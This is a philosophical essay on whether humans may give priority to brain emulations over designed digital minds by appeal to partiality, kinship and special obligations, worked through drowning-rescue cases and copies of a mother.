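# Partiality and Special Obligations as a Defence of Favouring Human-Derived Minds

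## Equal moral worth and special duties: what the defence claims

People who offer the partiality defence accept that emulations and designed minds can have equal moral worth, but hold that humans may still put emulations first, much as a parent puts her own child first or a state its own citizens. An emulation is a digital mind made by scanning a particular human brain and reproducing its workings on a computer. A designed mind is a digital mind that engineers build or train without copying any particular human brain. Emulations are the clearest example of human-derived minds, a wider class of minds whose structure descends from a particular human brain.

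Digital minds remain largely hypothetical, according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how a human brain might be emulated, a process they call "uploading". Technicians would scan the brain in very fine detail, perhaps by vitrifying it, slicing it and putting the slices under a microscope, which would destroy the original. They would combine the resulting map of neurons and connections with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse computes, then run the result as a program. If the scan captured everything relevant, the program should have roughly the original person's personality, memories and habits of thought.

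Suppose that two such minds work nights in a hospital pharmacy. Joan is an emulation of a pharmacist who has died, and Corin is a designed mind that wasn't modelled on anyone's brain. They catch the same dosing errors, are bored by the same paperwork, and would be equally frightened to learn that the hospital meant to switch them off. In this example, they differ only in where they came from. A real pair would also differ in their memories, since Joan remembers a childhood that somebody lived, while Corin either remembers none or seems to remember one that never took place. This doesn't affect the argument, which assumes their equal worth rather than inferring it from their being exactly alike. One night the server fails, and the technician on duty has time to move only one of them. May she choose Joan because Joan comes from a human being?

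### Status and ties

Philosophers discuss equal worth in terms of moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, on which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. Someone who smashes a rock may wrong its owner but not the rock, which has no moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes full moral status as including a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer and, on some views, strong reasons to help it and treat it fairly. These reasons apply to every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian. Joan and Corin therefore have the same basic claims on everyone, regardless of anyone's ties to either of them.

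Other reasons apply only to some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father, who has one reason not to kill his child because of the child's moral status and another because he is the child's father. It might be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, but this would not show that his child has higher moral status. The defence depends on this distinction between moral status and relationship. Even fairness requires equal shares only where no special relationship or prior claim is relevant.

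A special obligation is a duty that someone has toward some people but not toward everyone. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* show the contrast. If you know that someone has poisoned the drink of the woman beside you, you must warn her because of the kind of being she is, and so must anyone else who knows. If you have promised to remind a friend that he gave up alcohol for Lent, you must remind him, but a bystander who promised nothing does not share that duty.

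Associative duties are special obligations that come from a relationship or group membership and don't require a promise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose usage the literature follows, used the term for the responsibilities that social practice attaches to family, friends and neighbours. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, gives a longer list, which runs from children and spouses through colleagues and compatriots to "even members of the same species". Many people would dispute the inclusion of species, though few would dispute that of children.

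Partiality means giving someone's interests extra weight because of one's own tie to that person. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, trace a reason of partiality to an attachment that a person values for itself and not merely for what it brings, so a person without the attachment has no such reason. A nurse who has become Joan's close friend over years of night shifts plausibly has one. The nurse's reason does not apply to the technician, who has met neither Joan nor Corin and needs a reason of her own.

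### The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination

The obvious obstacle to favouring Joan is the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose for artificial minds. It holds that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, a difference in their origins (their ontogeny) does not give either of them a higher moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose a parallel principle about substrate, the material a mind runs on, which they defend by comparing substrate with skin colour. Bostrom had already stated in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) that being deliberately designed does not reduce a being's moral status.

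The case for the principle comes mostly from how people already think about human beings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that the idea is now widely accepted for humans, although the view that status depends on "bloodline or caste" has had influence, particularly in the past. Few people think that in vitro fertilisation or gamete selection lowers the resulting child's status. Opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned infant, once born, would have the same status as any other infant. Origin can still matter indirectly, through its effect on the mind. If a procedure during gestation caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would be different because it lacked a mind, and a child who lacked a brain through natural causes would have the same status.

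The argument so far seems to count against rescuing Joan on grounds of descent, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that a being's origin can still affect the duties that "particular moral agents" have toward it. Parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to another child, even a qualitatively identical one. The creators or owners of an artificial mind, they add, could have special duties to it in the same way. This possibility favours designed minds and so counts against the defence. Their conclusion that artificial minds should get the same treatment as qualitatively identical human ones covers only duties that stem from moral status.

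A defender of partiality can accept the principle in full, agree that Joan and Corin have the same status, and still hold that some humans owe more to Joan. But the words "particular moral agents" limit this defence. A mother's duty to her child gives the neighbours no reason to prefer that child to any other. Joan's origin can matter to the technician, a hospital board or a legislature only if each has a relation to Joan that creates a special duty, as parenthood does for the mother. The passage doesn't identify such a relation.

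### The argument in four steps

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, sketch the nearest thing to the defence, though they draw the line between humans and digital minds generally. One might hold, they suggest, that communities or species may privilege their own members over outsiders who have equal desert and equal moral status. They note that states already behave this way: most are more generous with welfare to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. They present this as a path someone could take, and they attach a warning to it. Moved to the line between emulations and designed minds, the argument runs:

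1. Emulations and designed minds have equal moral status.
2. Some ties justify a person or a group in giving priority to one being over others of equal status.
3. Humans have a tie of that kind to emulations and lack one to designed minds.
4. So humans may give emulations priority over designed minds.

The first step is an assumption. The second is controversial among philosophers, but less so among other people. Consequentialists, who judge an act only by how much good it produces, allow a parent to favour her child when doing so does the most good overall, but they think the tie itself gives her no further reason. Anyone who accepts this must give up a large part of ordinary morality along with the defence. The second step is also limited to *some* ties. Lange opens *Partiality and Meaning* by asking why friendship and love support partiality when hatred and racist commitments do not, and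 a defender needs some answer to that question before moving on.

Nearly all of the dispute is about the third step, which makes two claims. The first is that humans as such have a tie to emulations as such. Joan's friends have ties to her, but the argument must also apply to strangers, such as the technician. The main candidates for this tie are kinship, citizenship, membership of the human species and a shared human history, which would not all apply to the same people or the same minds.

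The other claim, that humans lack such a tie to designed minds, seems weaker because it generalises about how people will live, and exceptions are easy to foresee. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that people owe more to those who are closely integrated into their communities, and reply that digital minds working as administrators, advisers or personal assistants would then qualify too, and might be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a "digital elder" that has kept a community's traditions and advised its members for generations, and that they come to regard as something like an ancestor. If Corin has worked in the pharmacy for ten years and Joan arrived last week, closeness favours Corin. A defender can answer that only ties of descent count, but then descent must justify the priority without help from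 friendship or shared work.

Fear of being outnumbered does not justify favouring human-derived minds either. Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds, which can multiply as fast as someone can supply hardware, could exhaust a universal basic income or outvote everyone else. But emulations are also software and can multiply in the same way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the danger with an upload who keeps copying itself until its clan cannot pay the electricity bill. Rapid copying may be a reason to regulate reproduction, but not to prefer Joan to Corin.

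### How much priority, and whose

"Priority" can mean very different things, and a tie strong enough to justify a small preference may come nowhere near justifying a large one.

Tie-breaking priority favours one party only when the claims are otherwise equal. If the technician can move only one mind, and Joan and Corin stand to lose exactly the same, she picks Joan instead of tossing a coin. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Pugh and colleagues cite, doubts that species membership has this sort of value, but thinks that if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for fellow humans, which is not far from tie-breaking.

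Weighted priority counts one party's interests for more, so that they can outweigh somewhat stronger claims. Suppose a repair would give Joan two more years or Corin five. If the technician multiplies Joan's benefit by a weight *w*, she repairs Joan when *w* is greater than 2.5. Lange uses the same figures for friendship: a person might permissibly give two units of happiness to a long-term friend instead of five to a stranger. It is a separate question whether descent from a human brain could justify a weight like that of an old friendship.

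Exclusionary priority reserves a right or good for one party and denies it to the other. For example, a law might let emulations own property but bar designed minds from owning any. No value of *w* describes such a law, because nobody applying it compares Joan's interest with Corin's.

These differences in strength affect how well a common reply to outsiders' complaints works. Lange illustrates the complaint with a society of three. When A and B become close, C loses favours they might otherwise have done for C, loses out whenever they cannot help both C and each other, and sometimes finds that their new duties override what they owed C before. Defenders of special obligations reply that A and B now owe each other more but owe C no less. This is fairly convincing for tie-breaking, since Corin keeps his baseline claims and loses only when the competing claims are closely matched. The reply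 becomes less convincing as the weight grows, and it fails for an exclusionary rule that denies Corin something everyone owes him.

A permission to favour also differs from a duty to favour. If the technician is only permitted to favour Joan, she may move either Joan or Corin, but if she has a duty to favour Joan, she would wrong Joan by moving Corin instead. Lange notes that such duties can require a person to take risks she need not take for a stranger, and to help a sister first even when the stranger's need is more urgent. The four-step argument concludes only that favouring is permitted. To establish a duty, its second step would have to be the stronger claim that some ties require priority.

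Whether someone may show partiality also depends on the role in which they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may favour her own children over other people's in the care she gives, and still be impartial between the job candidates. The technician on duty is in a position more like her role on the committee than her role as a mother, so even a real tie to Joan might not entitle the technician to act on it at work.

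People have also felt ties to their own race and sex, and Pugh and colleagues take it as obvious that those ties cannot justify favouring anyone. They call the resulting difficulty the "discriminatory partiality" objection. To answer it in the case of Joan and Corin, a defender of partiality must explain why human descent should justify a preference that race and sex do not. Shulman and Bostrom ask more bluntly whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

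## A brother and two strangers drowning: why kin may come first

People doubt the claims of kinship less than those of almost any other relationship, so kinship is a good place to ask why a relationship should count at all. Pugh and colleagues imagine a rescuer on a pier, with two people drowning to the left and one to the right, who has time to reach only one side. Normally she ought to save the two, but they find it plausible that she may save the one on the right instead if he is her brother. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same philosophers replace the brother with a mother and add that on some views the rescuer must save her rather than two strangers. They use Simon Keller's term, the "puzzle of partiality", for the question of how a special relationship with someone can change what you owe them.

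Ruth can save either her brother or two strangers from drowning. According to ordinary morality, as Samuel Scheffler describes it in *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), we often owe family members much more than the limited help we owe everyone. A lifeguard with no relative in the water has only the general duty and should save the two, so Ruth's extra reason to save her brother must come from her tie to him. Mere likeness can't supply that reason, because the discriminatory partiality objection applies here too. She could not defend saving one person instead of two by saying that the one shared her race or sex.

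Let *w*, the weight used earlier for Joan's repair, now be the weight Ruth gives her brother's rescue against a stranger's. If the strangers' claims add up, she may save him ahead of *n* strangers as long as *w* is greater than *n*. With a weight of 2.5, she may save him ahead of two strangers but not three. Nobody has a method for calculating *w*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that W. D. Ross, who thought we must weigh special duties against general ones, gave no rule for doing so, and says there is probably no such rule. It also says that no plausible account lets special duties win every time, so *w* has some limit. There may be two limits, one on when Ruth must save her brother and another on when she may. Perhaps she must save him ahead of one stranger, may save him ahead of four, and must not save him ahead of forty.

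Philosophers disagree about what gives *w* its size, and this matters most for relatives who have never met.

### The value of a relationship and the value of a brother

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scheffler argues in "Relationships and Responsibilities" that we have good reason to value some of our relationships for themselves, and not only for what they bring us, and that valuing a relationship in this way includes seeing it as a source of special obligations. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having such obligations, whether or not we chose the relationship. The argument has some force, because if Ruth said that she treasured her brother but saw no more reason to save him than to save anyone else, we would wonder what she meant by "treasured".

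Niko Kolodny also bases partiality on relationships that are valuable for their own sake. This gives both philosophers an answer to the version of the pier case about race, since having the same skin colour as someone isn't a valuable relationship with them. On their view, *w* should increase with the value of the relationship. A brother Ruth has been close to all her life might outweigh several strangers, while one she fell out with twenty years ago might not outweigh two. Each additional stranger strengthens the case for saving the strangers without changing the value of the relationship, so at some point they outweigh the brother.

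The difficulty is deciding which relationships qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Scheffler's argument with an imaginary West Side Reading Group, whose organisers declare everyone in the neighbourhood a member. The group is pleasant and worthwhile, and a well-read resident has reason to value belonging to it, yet she hardly breaks an obligation by staying at home. A brother whom Ruth has never met raises the same difficulty. If a relationship is a history of dealings between two people, she has no relationship with him. If simply being his sister counts, and she has reason to value it, she might owe him something. Scheffler's argument doesn't specify which meaning applies. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, holds that only loving relationships can ground special duties of this kind. On her view, the unknown brother has no more claim on Ruth than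 anyone else in the water.

There is another worry about treating the value of the relationship as Ruth's reason for saving her brother. His death would surely be bad because he would die, but this account seems to imply that it would be bad because it would end their relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the main argument for the Individuals View, which Keller defends in *Partiality*. On this view, Ruth's reason is her brother's own worth as a person, together with the fact that he is drowning.

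But the two strangers have the same worth as Ruth's brother and are drowning too. Several philosophers reply that a relationship is an intensifier, meaning that it strengthens an existing reason rather than creating a new one. This fits the arithmetic, in which every life gives every rescuer a reason of strength 1. Ruth's tie to her brother multiplies her reason to save him by *w*, while her reason to save each stranger stays at 1. Defenders of priority for emulations should find this idea attractive because it lowers nobody's status. It still needs an explanation of why a relationship multiplies anything. It also works badly for duties such as loyalty, because we have no general reason to be loyal to everyone that friendship could strengthen.

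On this account Ruth's unknown brother has his full worth as a person, and she has every ordinary reason to save him. What he lacks is anything to raise his *w* above 1, if it takes friendship or love to do that. (A copy of a loved one, with the memories but without having lived the history, is harder to place.)

### Projects, promises and a division of labour

The philosopher Bernard Williams distrusted this whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values, cares and life-projects. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought that her being his wife should be enough for him, and that if he also reflects that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations,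 he has had "one thought too many".

Williams's example has one life on each side, so it doesn't settle what the husband should do when two or more strangers are drowning. Philosophers have drawn from Williams the Projects View, which holds that relationships give an agent reasons because they are important projects in the agent's life. This implies that *w* depends on how much of Ruth's life she has built around her brother. Williams offers no number for *w*, since he didn't believe that an ethical theory could supply a decision procedure.

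According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the Projects View, because it traces what Ruth owes her brother to facts about Ruth. The view also needs an extra condition to stop people who make their race the project of their lives from being justified in saving someone of their own race first. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, accepts that both projects and relationships support legitimate partiality but argues that there is an important asymmetry between them. One difference is that Ruth can give up the violin when it bores her, but it's much less clear that she can give up her brother and owe him nothing from then on. Suppose instead that her brother has spent ten years searching for her and she doesn't know he exists. On the Projects View, his project gives him reason to save her, but she has no project that gives her reason to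 save him, which seems a strange thing to believe about siblings.

Voluntarists start from a different puzzle. "I did not choose to be my mother's daughter or my brother's sister," writes Jeske, in *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations*, and she asks why such facts should matter morally. Friends look easier to explain because we choose them. A voluntarist holds that people acquire special obligations only through their own voluntary acts. Promises are the plainest example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a commitment can also build up through a long series of acts, none of which means much by itself. Thirty years of phone calls, small loans and lifts to the airport might be such a series. (Jeske's own position is not purely of this type. The encyclopedia lists her among those who think that the relationship itself, and not its value, grounds the duty.)

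For a voluntarist, then, the size of *w* depends on what Ruth has taken on. Most people think that a promise still binds when breaking it would do slightly more good, so a commitment can outweigh a small difference. But one additional death is not a small difference, and Ruth would need to have taken on a good deal to be entitled to let two people drown. For the unknown brother, towards whom she has taken on nothing, *w* is exactly 1. Voluntarism also implies that Ruth owes the parents who raised her nothing special beyond what she has taken on, which few people believe.

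On the last account, which is consequentialist, looking after one's own family is valuable only for its results. The results are often good because we know what our relatives need, our affection keeps us helping them, and neglect hurts more when it comes from people we rely on. Frank Jackson compares this to policing a crowd, where officers may do more good if each watches one section than if they all roam and help wherever they can. Robert Goodin derives special duties from a general duty to protect those who are vulnerable to our choices.

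These are good reasons for Ruth to visit her brother in hospital, but most of them don't apply at the pier. She doesn't need to know a man's tastes to pull him out of the sea, and all three swimmers are equally vulnerable to her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consequentialist who can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger must choose the stranger, unless that choice has further bad effects on her character or the friendship. So two strangers are enough to outweigh the brother. Railton (1984) argues that a sophisticated consequentialist should still cultivate the dispositions that close relationships require, because nobody who calculated all the time could love anyone. Ruth would then save her brother out of a disposition she was right to acquire. Her act would still be wrong on this theory, though blameless, and each additional stranger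 would make it worse. The best disposition would presumably stop favouring her brother well before there were forty strangers.

Railton's view explains why we should want people to be like Ruth, but it doesn't support the judgement that she is permitted to save her brother. It helps even less in the case of the brother she has never met, since there is no affection to protect and no special knowledge to use.

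### Brothers who have never met

Two variants of the case change who is in the water. In the first, the man on the right grew up with Ruth after her parents adopted him as a baby, and the two share no known ancestor. In the second, he is her full genetic brother, whom her parents gave up at birth. She learned his name from a DNA-matching site last week, and they have never spoken.

On each account, the adopted brother has whatever priority a brother by birth has, because he and Ruth have the shared history, affection, commitments and knowledge of each other on which the various accounts rely. Descent therefore isn't necessary for a brother's priority. The case of the separated brother tests whether descent contributes anything by itself, and so far that question remains open only on the accounts based on relationships.

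Many people will still feel that he has some claim on Ruth. This feeling has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since creatures disposed to protect their genetic relatives leave more copies of their genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly says that explaining a belief this way doesn't show it to be false. Natural selection may also have given us our trust in basic rules of logic. But we have independent grounds for trusting logic, and someone who thinks that descent matters in itself needs independent grounds for that too.

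Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, describes a case in which you must place a newborn with one of two families, the Abbots or the Babbots. The families match in income, values and personality, and you can even imagine that the two mothers are twins, as are the two fathers. The baby is the Abbots' biological child. Other things being equal, it seems that the Abbots should have it. Haslanger accepts this but observes that the explanation may be the Abbots' rights rather than any interest of the baby's. If the Abbots don't want to raise the child, it seems perfectly acceptable to place it with the Babbots.

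If the twins are identical, the baby is genetically as close to the Babbots as to the Abbots, so shared genes can't be the reason to favour the Abbots. The remaining reasons are that the Abbots produced this child and that Ms Abbot carried it for nine months. Unlike merely resembling someone, making them and caring for them both involve doing something.

The same distinction matters for sperm donors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Archard holds that people who cause a child to exist must ensure that someone looks after it adequately, though they need not do so themselves. A donor could meet this duty by leaving the child to willing parents. Defenders of this causal theory need to specify which causes count, since a landlord who rents a couple their bedroom also helps to bring their child about. Brake and Cutas (2025), in *What Do We Owe Our Genetic Relatives?*,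 apply this objection to donors. The clinic's staff use the donated material, and the intended parents decide when to conceive and whose gametes to use, so they all seem at least as directly involved in causing the child to exist as the donor is. Even if the causal theory succeeds, it doesn't explain why the donor's sister or his other children would owe the child anything, since they caused nothing. Siblings separated at birth are the purest case of descent, because neither has made, raised or chosen the other.

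### Relatives as mirrors

J. David Velleman has made the best-known case that biological ties matter even without a shared life. According to the abstract of *Family History*, knowing one's relatives gives a kind of self-knowledge "of irreplaceable value in the life-task of identity formation". The essay, reprinted in *Beyond Price* (Velleman 2015), starts from how little of what we know about ourselves we can put into words. I can recognise a cousin's walk without being able to describe it, and Velleman thinks that a person's grasp of her own temperament and manner is largely of this sort. She knows that she is *like this*, but introspection adds little to that knowledge, and when she looks in a mirror she is already posing. He argues that her parents, brothers and sisters let her see the same deep-seated traits from the outside. They also show her what somebody with those traits can make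 of a life, and what tends to go wrong.

Velleman thinks ancestors also give a person's life a place in a longer story. His great-grandparents were Russian Jewish emigrants, and he wonders whether the restlessness that makes him a malcontent is the same quality that twice drove them to move on. He admits this is speculation, but a person with no access to her family's past can't even speculate in this way. According to a review he cites, about half of adopted people look for their birth parents at some point.

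Velleman concludes from this that it is wrong to conceive a child with anonymously donated sperm or eggs, because the parents deliberately cut the child off from half of its relatives. He doesn't condemn adoption, because an adopted child already exists and needs someone to raise it. He also doesn't accept that the gift of life compensates a donor-conceived child for this loss. A child who was never conceived would not have been deprived of anything, so existence can't make up for a disadvantage that the parents imposed at conception.

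Haslanger, who has two adopted children and has worked to build close relationships with their birth families, replies that he has mistaken one useful source of self-knowledge for a necessary one. Friends, adoptive relatives and characters in novels can also show us what we are like. We already need some idea of ourselves to recognise anyone as similar, and the similarities we notice depend heavily on what we have learned from our society to look for. A friend once remarked that Haslanger's son Isaac looked like her. Nobody had said so before, because Isaac is Black and she is white, and people who see that a parent and child differ in skin colour don't look for other resemblances.

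The studies Haslanger cites don't suggest that adopted people are damaged. One found no significant differences in behaviour and characteristics between adopted children and matched children living with biological parents. Another found that adopted adults were doing about as well in life as their friends. Most of the differences it found were between those who had searched for their birth families and everyone else. The searchers had lower self-esteem, less support and more depression. Haslanger acknowledges that these problems could be either a cause or a result of searching.

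This evidence counts against the idea that a person needs contact with biological relatives to be psychologically healthy. It is weaker evidence against the claim that she would learn something from them, since people can be cheerful and still know themselves badly. I think Velleman can still make that more modest claim. His stronger claim, that nothing else can replace this knowledge, is harder to defend, especially given his use of Nathan and Golda. He draws on their story without having known them, and Haslanger notes that adopted and donor-conceived people can often build stories from records in the same way.

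Haslanger also explains why the lack of biological relatives can nevertheless hurt. Adam Smith observed that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Knowing one's biological family may be a good of this kind. In a society that treats the biological family as the normal one, people who can't answer questions about theirs are stigmatised, and contact may help. Haslanger calls such a society "bionormative" and would rather change its expectations than make every family conform to them. She still thinks that children should have basic knowledge of their origins where it is available. After reading her reconstruction of his argument, Velleman wrote to her that it concerned what we owe to people we are considering bringing into existence, not what we owe to everyone.

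That correction matters at the pier, where everybody already exists. Even if Velleman's essay is entirely right, it doesn't follow that Ruth may let two strangers drown to save a brother she has never met. Velleman argues that knowing him would be good for her. If she saved him for that reason, she would be saving him because he could help her understand herself, which is a worse form of the mistake of saving a brother for the sake of the relationship. Besides, his usefulness would come from his resemblance to her, and Velleman himself says that he would recognise an unrelated double by the same sense of resemblance with which he knows himself. So an unrelated person, or even a designed mind, who happened to be very like Ruth might teach her more about herself than a brother who wasn't.

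### What descent adds without a shared life

Brake and Cutas take the argument from self-knowledge further than its supporters usually do. They consider Daniel Groll's milder version, which holds that donors should be identifiable because many donor-conceived people want to know who their donors are, and this interest is worthwhile even though there are other ways to form an identity. They reply that a donor's name tells you almost nothing about what you are like. Even a written self-description can mislead, and one meeting isn't much better. To gain the self-knowledge the argument appeals to, you would need a relationship with the donor, with repeated and fairly intimate contact.

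The claim also extends to other relatives. An aunt or half-brother might resemble you more than the donor does, and a person who has lost touch with her family might want the same knowledge as someone conceived from donated sperm. Brake and Cutas argue that if the interest is strong enough to create a duty, it also creates duties for cousins and siblings who had no part in anyone's conception. If it is too weak for that, it can't weigh heavily against donors either. They also defend a right to refuse relationships, since an unwanted one can do real harm. For example, someone who has just discovered her father's affair may be in no state to befriend the half-sister born from it.

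Margaret Little, whom they quote, takes a more modest view. She thinks a biological connection can give someone a claim to our openness to a relationship, though not to the relationship itself. On this view, Ruth shouldn't throw away her brother's letter unread. She might owe him an answer, some family medical history and perhaps an afternoon, and if all goes well they may one day have the kind of tie that could justify saving him over two strangers. Brake and Cutas would question whether she has even this duty, but I think it's about as much as she could plausibly owe him because of descent alone.

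None of it gives the separated brother much of a claim to be saved first. If Ruth had to choose between him and one stranger, she might reasonably let their connection decide, much as she might otherwise toss a coin. If she had to choose between him and two strangers, I can't find anything in these arguments that would justify saving him. She may save the brother she grew up with because of the history they share, and she has no such history with this man.

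If the technician's only reason for favouring Joan, the emulated pharmacist, is her descent from a human being, it gives her at most a tie-breaking priority over Corin. Even this is generous, because the separated brother is at least *Ruth's* relative. Joan's descent connects her with one dead pharmacist and that pharmacist's family, and the technician is not a member of that family.

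## The emulation of one's own mother: whether kinship survives copying

The technician has no family connection with Joan, but suppose the dead pharmacist had a grown-up daughter, Nell. If kinship gives anyone a reason to favour an emulation, it gives Nell a reason to favour Joan, provided that the tie between mother and daughter passes to an emulation of the mother.

### A mother who dies in the scanner

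In the simplest version, Nell's mother goes into the scanner, her body dies there, and Joan wakes up on a server. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) calls this destructive uploading. Optimists think the upload is the same person as the original, while pessimists think it is somebody else and the scanner has killed the original. People who believe survival consists in the continuation of memories and other mental states tend to be optimists, and those who believe it requires a living brain or body tend to be pessimists. Chalmers leans towards optimism but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo the procedure himself.

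If the optimists are right, Nell's mother, Joan, has had a drastic operation but is still the woman who sat up with her when Nell had measles. Nell still owes her company, help and gratitude. Joan also keeps whatever weight *w* she had on the day before the scan, on every account of kinship that gave Ruth's brother some priority.

If the pessimists are right, Nell's mother is dead, and Joan is a new person, a few hours old, with inherited memories. Thomas Hurka discusses a somewhat similar case in *The justification of national partiality*, where he asks which relations make it appropriate to care more about some people than about others. One of his examples, which *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* recounts, is a cloned replica of a man's wife. The replica has all the qualities the man values in his wife but no history with him, and Hurka thinks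 he has no reason to be partial to the replica. If good qualities were enough, he would have as much reason to favour the replica as to favour his wife, so a shared history must matter too.

In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau describes a $2.3 million project at the University of Texas to clone Missy, a dog with wealthy owners. The owners acknowledged that the clone would not be Missy, but apparently thought it would be the next best thing.

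A cloned puppy would have to learn who its owners were, but Joan already loves Nell. She greets Nell by her childhood nickname and asks whether the damp in the back bedroom has come back. Her memories and love make her very different from a replica that has only the wife's good qualities, but they don't supply the shared history that Hurka thought was missing. On the pessimistic view, Joan remembers the measles without having been there, and on their first morning she and Nell have no more shared history than the man and the replica.

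Derek Parfit thought that a copy of a person could take the original's place in our affections. He imagined a community in which, once a year, a machine destroys everyone over thirty and makes a healthier copy of each, with the same memories. He claimed that if he moved there and fell in love with a woman called Mary Smith, he would love her copy, and ought to. Milligan, in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, grants that it would be very hard not to love the copy and that there might be good reasons to love her, but denies that these would all be the same as the reasons for loving the original.

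Milligan's example is Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean sends the widower Kelvin a duplicate of his dead wife, Rheya. Some of Kelvin's reasons for loving Rheya apply only to the original, such as that she was there when he was weak and came to love him through her own agency. Others, such as her sense of humour, apply to both women. Still others apply only to the duplicate, whose thoughts and desires grew out of somebody else's past, which makes her vulnerable in a way his wife never was. Milligan concludes that Kelvin's love for the duplicate is a new love, though he would hardly have felt it without the old one.

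On the pessimistic view, this seems about right for Nell. She can't owe Joan gratitude for bringing her up, since Joan didn't do it. But she owes something to a person who loves her, knows her better than anyone else alive and woke up this morning without a past of her own. That is a good deal more than Ruth owed a brother she had never met. Milligan also observes that the duplicate's love comes ready-made, as a parent's does, while a wife's love has to be won. This contrast matters less to Nell, who never had to win her mother's love. After five years of Sunday calls, she and Joan will also have a history that neither of them inherited. By then optimists and pessimists should give Nell much the same advice, except about what she owes Joan for the years before the copying.

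Parfit (1984) goes further and argues that when the scanner destroys the original, optimists and pessimists may not disagree about anything real. "She is my mother" and "she is someone exactly like my mother" would be two descriptions of the same outcome. He imagines surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. The patient is plainly Parfit at one end of the range and plainly not at the other, but it is hard to believe that a few extra cells somewhere in between make the difference between life and death. In the middle, he thinks, asking whether the patient is still Parfit is an empty question. If he is right, Nell already has all the facts once she knows that her mother's memories, character and affections have carried on and her mother's brain hasn't. She must still decide which of these facts a daughter's duties depend on.

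Parfit's critics reply that people aren't interchangeable with copies. *Identity, relation r, and what matters* (1996) points out that nearly everyone treats some objects as irreplaceable, and says this is because they treat some person as irreplaceable. Grau, in *Love and History*, argues that we can't understand the historical side of love without the idea of irreplaceability. Nell might well refuse to exchange her mother's wedding ring for a perfect copy, but that doesn't settle whether Joan is a replacement for her mother. Joan isn't a replacement if enough of Nell's mother continues in her.

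A slower procedure makes it easier to believe that kinship survives copying. Chalmers describes tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until a computer does all the work of the brain. Suppose this takes six months and Nell visits her mother every day. She does not meet a new woman on any of those days, yet the program at the end could be exactly like Joan. A pessimist can insist that her mother died during those months, though they cannot give a date. But few daughters would stop visiting, and it would be strange if Nell's obligations depended entirely on whether the copying took six months or an afternoon.

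### A mother who survives the scan

Now suppose the scanner does no damage. Nell's mother goes home, Joan wakes up on the server, and both expect Nell for lunch on Sunday.

Chalmers gives the parallel case of Dave, whose scan leaves a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave, whatever other rights he has, does not. By the same reasoning, Nell's mother keeps her house and her relationship with her daughter. If Nell could save only one of the two women, she should save the biological one.

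This is a problem for the optimists. If Joan isn't Nell's mother when the mother survives, it is hard to see how killing the mother could turn Joan into her, so perhaps Joan wasn't her mother in the first version either. The optimists could appeal to the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. Joan then counts as the mother only if no better candidate is alive. Chalmers notes that some people will dislike making anyone's survival depend on outside facts. Such dependence is less strange in an account of Nell's *duties*, because what relatives owe one another often depends on who else is around. An aunt, for example, owes her nephew much more once his parents have died.

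In Parfit's own version, a man steps out of a scanner that has copied him to Mars but damaged his heart, leaving him a few days to live. Over a video link, his copy promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book, and this consoles him a little. Parfit thinks it should console him a great deal, because being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival. For the children, much depends on how long the original and the copy have both been alive. If Nell's mother died a week after her scan, Joan would have missed one week out of forty years. If her mother died twenty years after it, Joan would have missed two decades of their birthdays and quarrels.

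While both women are alive, Joan is in a painful position, because she remembers a home and a daughter that now belong to someone else. Nell might reasonably treat her as a close aunt, visiting her, helping when things go wrong, and giving her a *w* above 1 but well below her mother's. No philosopher has fixed that figure, and other daughters might feel more or less than this without being mistaken.

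### Ten copies of Joan

Suppose again that the mother has died, but that the technicians now start nine more copies of Joan, so that ten are running at once. Each remembers the measles and wants Nell to ring on Sunday.

If *w* is 2.5 and every copy inherits it, the ten together count as much as 25 strangers, so Nell may save them ahead of 24. The day before, she could have saved Joan ahead of only two. Nobody has brought up a child or kept a promise in the meantime, so it's hard to see where the extra priority could have come from.

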